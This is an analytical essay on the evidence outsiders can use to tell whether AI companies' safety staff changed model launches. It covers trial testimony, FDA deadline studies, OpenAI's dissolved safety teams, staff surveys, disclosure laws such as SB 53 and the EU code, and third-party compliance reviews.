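Litigants choose the evidence a court sees. Musk's lawyers called Campbell and played the parts of Murati's deposition that served their case. If OpenAI's files contain ten reviews that improved a model, Musk had no reason to bring them up. Schizer, who criticised OpenAI's governance, estimated that Musk's side had so far paid him between $300,000 and $375,000. The other side can correct some of this with its own exhibits, but neither side is trying to present a fair sample of launches.

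Memories also fade, and the Indian test had taken place about three and a half years before the trial. The Challenger commission, by contrast, questioned its main witnesses within weeks of the launch. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, the same month its directors fired and then reinstated Altman. Witnesses who lived through that month may now remember earlier disagreements as more sinister than they seemed at the time, or as less sinister if they took Altman's side.

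The largest distortion comes from why people sue or investigate. A lawsuit requires somebody with a grievance, and a public inquiry usually follows a disaster, so lawyers and investigators look for ignored warnings and skipped reviews. When safety staff win an argument, there is usually no injured party, so nobody questions the executives who listened to them under oath. One exception is that Murati got a model reviewed, but the jury heard about it only because of what she said Altman had told her beforehand.

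NASA had already postponed Challenger's flight several times that January, for reasons including bad weather at an emergency landing site in Africa and a stuck hatch handle. If Lund had stood by his engineers, the January 28 launch would have been postponed too. Thiokol's charts would have stayed in its files, and no commission would have asked Boisjoly what he said on the call.

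## Comparisons across launches and the records now required

Lawsuits and inquiries reveal only the disputes that somebody had a reason to pursue, and most witnesses have something at stake. Researchers who studied drug approvals avoided both problems by comparing several hundred of one agency's decisions, without having to ask the people who made them for their reasons. AI companies also make a series of similar decisions, so outsiders might hope to learn how safety staff affect launches in the same way.

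### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new drugs companies may sell. In the two decades before 1992, it faced no real time limit. That year Congress let it charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. It had six months for the most urgent drugs and, from 1997, ten months for most others.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous later. They counted a drug as dangerous if it left the market for safety reasons or if the FDA gave it a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline met this definition, compared with 3% of the others.

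The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that the team had omitted "four or five" black box warnings, but replied that many were also missing from the agency's own records. He put the raw data online with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others.

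Those percentages come to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few errors matter a lot. The correction alone cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly five to about three. If four of the 13 drugs did not belong on the list, the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

A later and larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), compared drugs reviewed under the deadlines with drugs that had taken equally long to review before the deadlines existed. The comparison was needed because a drug that takes ten months to review may simply be a hard case, and hard cases may be more dangerous whether or not there is a deadline. The study found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that those approvals led to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Data on the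 FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush had cut short the final discussions.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, objected that the 2012 study left out obvious differences between the drugs and still contained errors. With a cleaned data set, they found the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the first study in 2008, so he had a reason to defend the agency, but anyone can check this kind of objection against the data.

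*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) reports a similar pattern with informal deadlines. Around the world, approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and drugs approved at those times have more serious side effects, including deaths. This is some evidence that hurried reviews miss safety problems, but it doesn't settle who was right about the FDA's formal deadlines.

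The FDA dispute is useful for thinking about AI launches because the two sides could argue about a list of drugs. They had every approval, the dates on which each review began and ended, a deadline that the reviewers hadn't chosen for themselves, and a public measure of what went wrong afterwards. Nobody had to decide whether an FDA reviewer was honest. But even when the method works, it only estimates how deadlines affected approvals on average. It doesn't show whether any reviewer had asked for more time on a particular drug.

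### Closing a safety team

The closest parallel at AI companies to the FDA's change of rules is the closing of a safety team. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left, and its AGI Readiness team that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. If safety staff change launches, one might expect OpenAI to have delayed or restricted fewer launches afterwards.

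OpenAI has only a few major launches a year, which is too few for this test. Suppose, for illustration, that it changed four of six launches in the year before a closure and two of six in the year after. If the closure had no effect and the six changed launches fell at random among the twelve, the first year would still get four or more of them about 28% of the time. The count would have to fall from five to one before chance became an unlikely explanation.

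The two teams were also the wrong ones to study. Both worked mainly on dangers from future AI, so OpenAI could close them without removing anyone whose main job was to test the next model.

Closing a team did not remove all its members from the company. OpenAI said it was integrating the Superalignment group more deeply across its research, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). Brundage said the AGI Readiness staff were "distributed among other teams", according to Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024). The economists went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage didn't specify where the rest were going.

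It isn't clear whether the reorganisations should have increased or reduced safety staff's influence on launches. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), companies that have broken up safety teams argue that the work is better done throughout the company, while critics answer that a dedicated team is more likely to get resources and a role in decisions. A safety researcher who moves to a product team might lose the backing of like-minded colleagues but hear about launch plans months earlier.

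A before-and-after comparison also needs a clear dividing date. When the Superalignment closure became public on May 17, OpenAI said that the change had begun "weeks ago". It had launched GPT-4o four days earlier, after reportedly giving staff nine days for safety tests, so the launch could count as before or after the change. Staff were also leaving during this period. By August, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of human-level AI remained, and he thought the departures were "just people sort of individually giving up" (Fortune, 2024). Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by then, so even a simple headcount relies on a former employee's estimate.

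Too much else changed in the same months to isolate the effect of safety staff. The board's new Safety and Security Committee should have made delays more likely. Mira Murati, who according to Meyer often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial side, announced her departure on September 25. On the same day, Sam Altman announced the leader of a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded about a year and a half later, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In September OpenAI also released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and testers had to work out what new dangers that brought.

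Researchers often address such problems by adding a comparison group. If the number of changed launches fell at OpenAI after May 2024 but not at its competitors, the closure would be a more plausible explanation. But Axios noted that Google and Meta had also reorganised in ways that scattered their safety teams, so neither can serve as an example of a company that left its team alone.

Even if a company had hundreds of launches and closed its safety team while nothing else changed, outsiders would not know the planned launch dates. The FDA's deadlines let Carpenter measure how close each approval came to being late, but outsiders have no comparable deadline for a model's launch.

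Outsiders could more easily copy the method of Cohen and colleagues. AI companies announce the dates of their conferences in advance and have an obvious reason to hurry a model out before one. A researcher could compare models released in the week before a conference with other models, counting how often the company later withdrew or urgently repaired models in each group. With enough launches, the comparison might show whether haste leads to worse releases. It would not show whether safety staff had objected to the haste, or what happened when the company did as they asked.

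### Asking the staff

An anonymous survey would still rely on insiders' accounts, but not on any single person's. A large enough sample could also include people who would never resign or talk to a reporter.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI, has developed such a survey with Coventry University. It invites employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The main part takes five minutes, and an optional second part takes ten. AIWI recruits through what it calls "verified entry points" and includes questions about the industry that an impostor would probably get wrong. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer.

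The survey covers what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for reporting them. AIWI does not list launches among the survey's subjects. AIWI plans to publish a report, but its description of the survey does not give the number of respondents, the response rate or any findings.

Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, cited an earlier anonymous survey by the same nonprofit, then called OAISIS, as evidence that AI employees either did not know of any channel for reporting concerns or feared retaliation if they used one. They gave no sample size or response rate. They quoted an employee who expected official channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI used the same sentence in a 2025 campaign, but attributed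 it to an insider and described its evidence as interviews. The findings may therefore rest on a small number of conversations, which would be enough to show that some employees are afraid but not how many.

Other attempts to learn what happens inside the companies reveal even less about launches. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covers a report commissioned by the US government that described significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action against catastrophic risks from AI, sends companies a questionnaire when it grades them on safety. Five of nine completed it in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The response rate is at least clear, but companies have the same motives when answering the questionnaire as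 when explaining a delay.

None of these surveys is known to include a question about whether staff have changed a launch. The answers to such a question would be hard to interpret if most people ignored the survey. Suppose 1,000 safety staff received it, 200 answered and 120 of those said yes. The reported figure would be 60%, but the figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 12%, if everyone who didn't answer would have said no, to 92%, if they would all have said yes. A dozen of the 120 might also be describing the same launch, each believing that their own objection was decisive.

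Companies could publish better figures from their own files. AIWI's campaign asked them to report how many internal concerns they receive and what comes of them, and found that no major AI company did so in 2025. If a company reported 40 concerns and 15 resulting changes, outsiders could compare the public cases with those totals. The totals would still omit objections that testers raise in launch meetings but never file.

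### What companies must now write down

Several laws and agreements now require AI companies to create records about their models, even if no one has complained. Some of these records come closer than others to showing who changed a launch, though the requirements were not written for that purpose.

| Record | Who sees it | Planned date required? | Staff objections required? | Reason for a launch change required? |
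|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: report on a new model | The public | No | No | No |
| California: summaries on internal use | State officials | No | No | No |
| EU code: model report | The EU's AI Office, with at most a summary for the public | No | No | Partly |
| New York: safety rules and incident reports | The public sees the rules, and state officials see the incidents | No | No | No |
| State agreements with OpenAI | OpenAI's safety committee, and state attorneys general if they ask | No | No | No |

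Under California's SB 53, a company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, one of the most powerful AI models. The largest companies must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. The report must include the release date, but it need not include any earlier planned date. Readers can therefore learn which risks the company tested for, but not whether the tests delayed the release.

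Large companies must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These could cover a model that never reaches the public. If OpenAI had used GPT-6.1 Astra internally, for example, the model might appear in a summary, whereas a report due on release would never exist for a cancelled model. But companies largely decide what the summaries contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies should disclose about internal use.

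SB 53 does require a written reason for one kind of change. A large company that materially changes its safety framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This addresses a problem described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which found that some companies had weakened their commitments and that, without a log of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. Suppose a company raises a threshold in May and releases a model in June that the old threshold would have held back. The published justification would show that the threshold had changed and when, but it would not have to mention a tester who opposed the change.

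The frameworks limit what anyone can conclude from a company's compliance with them. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like a pause, and left it unclear who had the final say. SB 53 lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

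A vague rule makes it more likely that a person's judgement affected a launch, but it doesn't help outsiders find out whose. If a framework requires a model scoring above 50 on some test to wait for a certain safeguard, the rule alone can explain the delay, and the people who ran the test might have had no influence beyond reporting the score. If the company only "may consider" waiting under the framework, somebody had to decide to wait.

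The European record comes closest to what they need. The EU's AI Act regulates companies that sell powerful general-purpose models in Europe, and a company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Before putting such a model on the market, signatories send the EU's AI Office a model report, which must justify accepting the remaining risks and describe how they decided to go ahead, including whether outside parties such as independent evaluators contributed.

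A company could satisfy that last requirement with one sentence saying that its chief executive approved the release on the advice of a safety panel. The code doesn't require it to add that the panel had first asked for three more weeks and a new filter. The AI Office could ask follow-up questions, but the public would see a summary at most. The report also concerns a decision to proceed, so a company that cancels a model has no such decision to describe.

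New York's RAISE Act resembles the California law and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A dated incident report could help with a case like OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, where it matters whether the company paused before or after it learned of a problem. The report would show when the company knew about the incident, but not what staff had been asking for beforehand.

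Under its October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI must also let its Safety and Security Committee keep the power to require safeguards, and even to halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. An order halting such a release would be unusually good evidence of why the launch changed, because it would rule out the thresholds as the reason. But the agreements do not require OpenAI to publish such an order, and Zico Kolter treats the committee's proceedings as confidential. The attorneys general could ask to see them, but have no particular reason to publish what they find.

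Companies have a legitimate reason to keep planned dates out of all these records, since a rival could use them. Charnock and colleagues considered the same problem for other commercial secrets, such as which models a company is developing from which. They proposed giving the information to regulators and auditors first and to the public after a short delay. This approach would suit planned launch dates better than many of the things they discuss, because a planned date loses most of its commercial value once the launch has happened.

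### Outside reviewers and silent staff

An outside reviewer with access to a company's files could see what the published reports leave out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies hire independent reviewers to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to such reviews.

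A review could reveal more about a launch if the reviewer sees more. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. Such a review would be useless for attribution. In the middle version, the reviewer also reads internal reports and interviews staff, and the company publishes the overall result. In the most thorough version, the reviewer also examines how staff carry out the procedures and inspects the company's technical systems. The public gets a summary, and selected outsiders, such as government bodies, get the detailed results.

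The most thorough reviewer would probably see planned dates, recommendations and the replies to them, but would be checking whether the company had followed its rules, not who changed a launch. OpenAI's rules let the chief executive overrule the Safety Advisory Group. After an overruling, a reviewer could confirm that the group gave its advice, that the chief executive read it and that the launch went ahead, and correctly report full compliance. The summary might not mention the overruled recommendation.

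Reviews could also add another possible cause of a launch change. Homewood and colleagues suggest that in the two more demanding versions, a company would delay certain actions until it complied with the most important parts of its framework. If a reviewer finds an unfinished test and the company postpones a model, a tester who had been complaining about it for a month may deserve some of the credit, or the company may have ignored the tester until the reviewer raised the same problem.

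All of this assumes that staff talk openly to the reviewer. Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship among the practical obstacles, but they also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. Which happens more often may depend on how the review is arranged. To control costs and protect secrets, Homewood and colleagues recommend that the company appoint a liaison for the reviewer, and they suggest that its lawyers might oversee which documents the reviewer gets. These precautions are reasonable, but they could easily lead a nervous tester to conclude that management will learn who said what.

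Self-censorship can hide staff objections from a reviewer. If five employees objected to a launch and each independently had a 40% chance of telling the reviewer, the chance of the reviewer hearing from none of them would be only about 8%. If fear cut each person's chance to 10%, that figure would rise to 59%. A report that "no staff raised concerns" would be fairly good evidence that nobody objected in the first case and nearly worthless in the second, and the reviewer may not know which case applies. Legal protection for whistleblowers might help, but it would do little to stop a manager from quietly excluding someone from meetings.

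Staff may also change what they write once they know that a reviewer will read it. Some will raise their worries by phone, leaving no record in the file. Others will write a cautious memo before every launch so that nobody can blame them later. A reviewer can allow for that by counting the memos that led to no change. The phone calls are harder to recover, especially in an annual review, which may come ten months after the launch.

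Homewood and colleagues suggest that employees could read a lightly redacted version of the reviewer's report under a nondisclosure agreement. A tester could then see whether the reviewer had missed an objection. But to correct the report, the tester would have to come forward at the same company, where their reasons for keeping quiet the first time would still apply.
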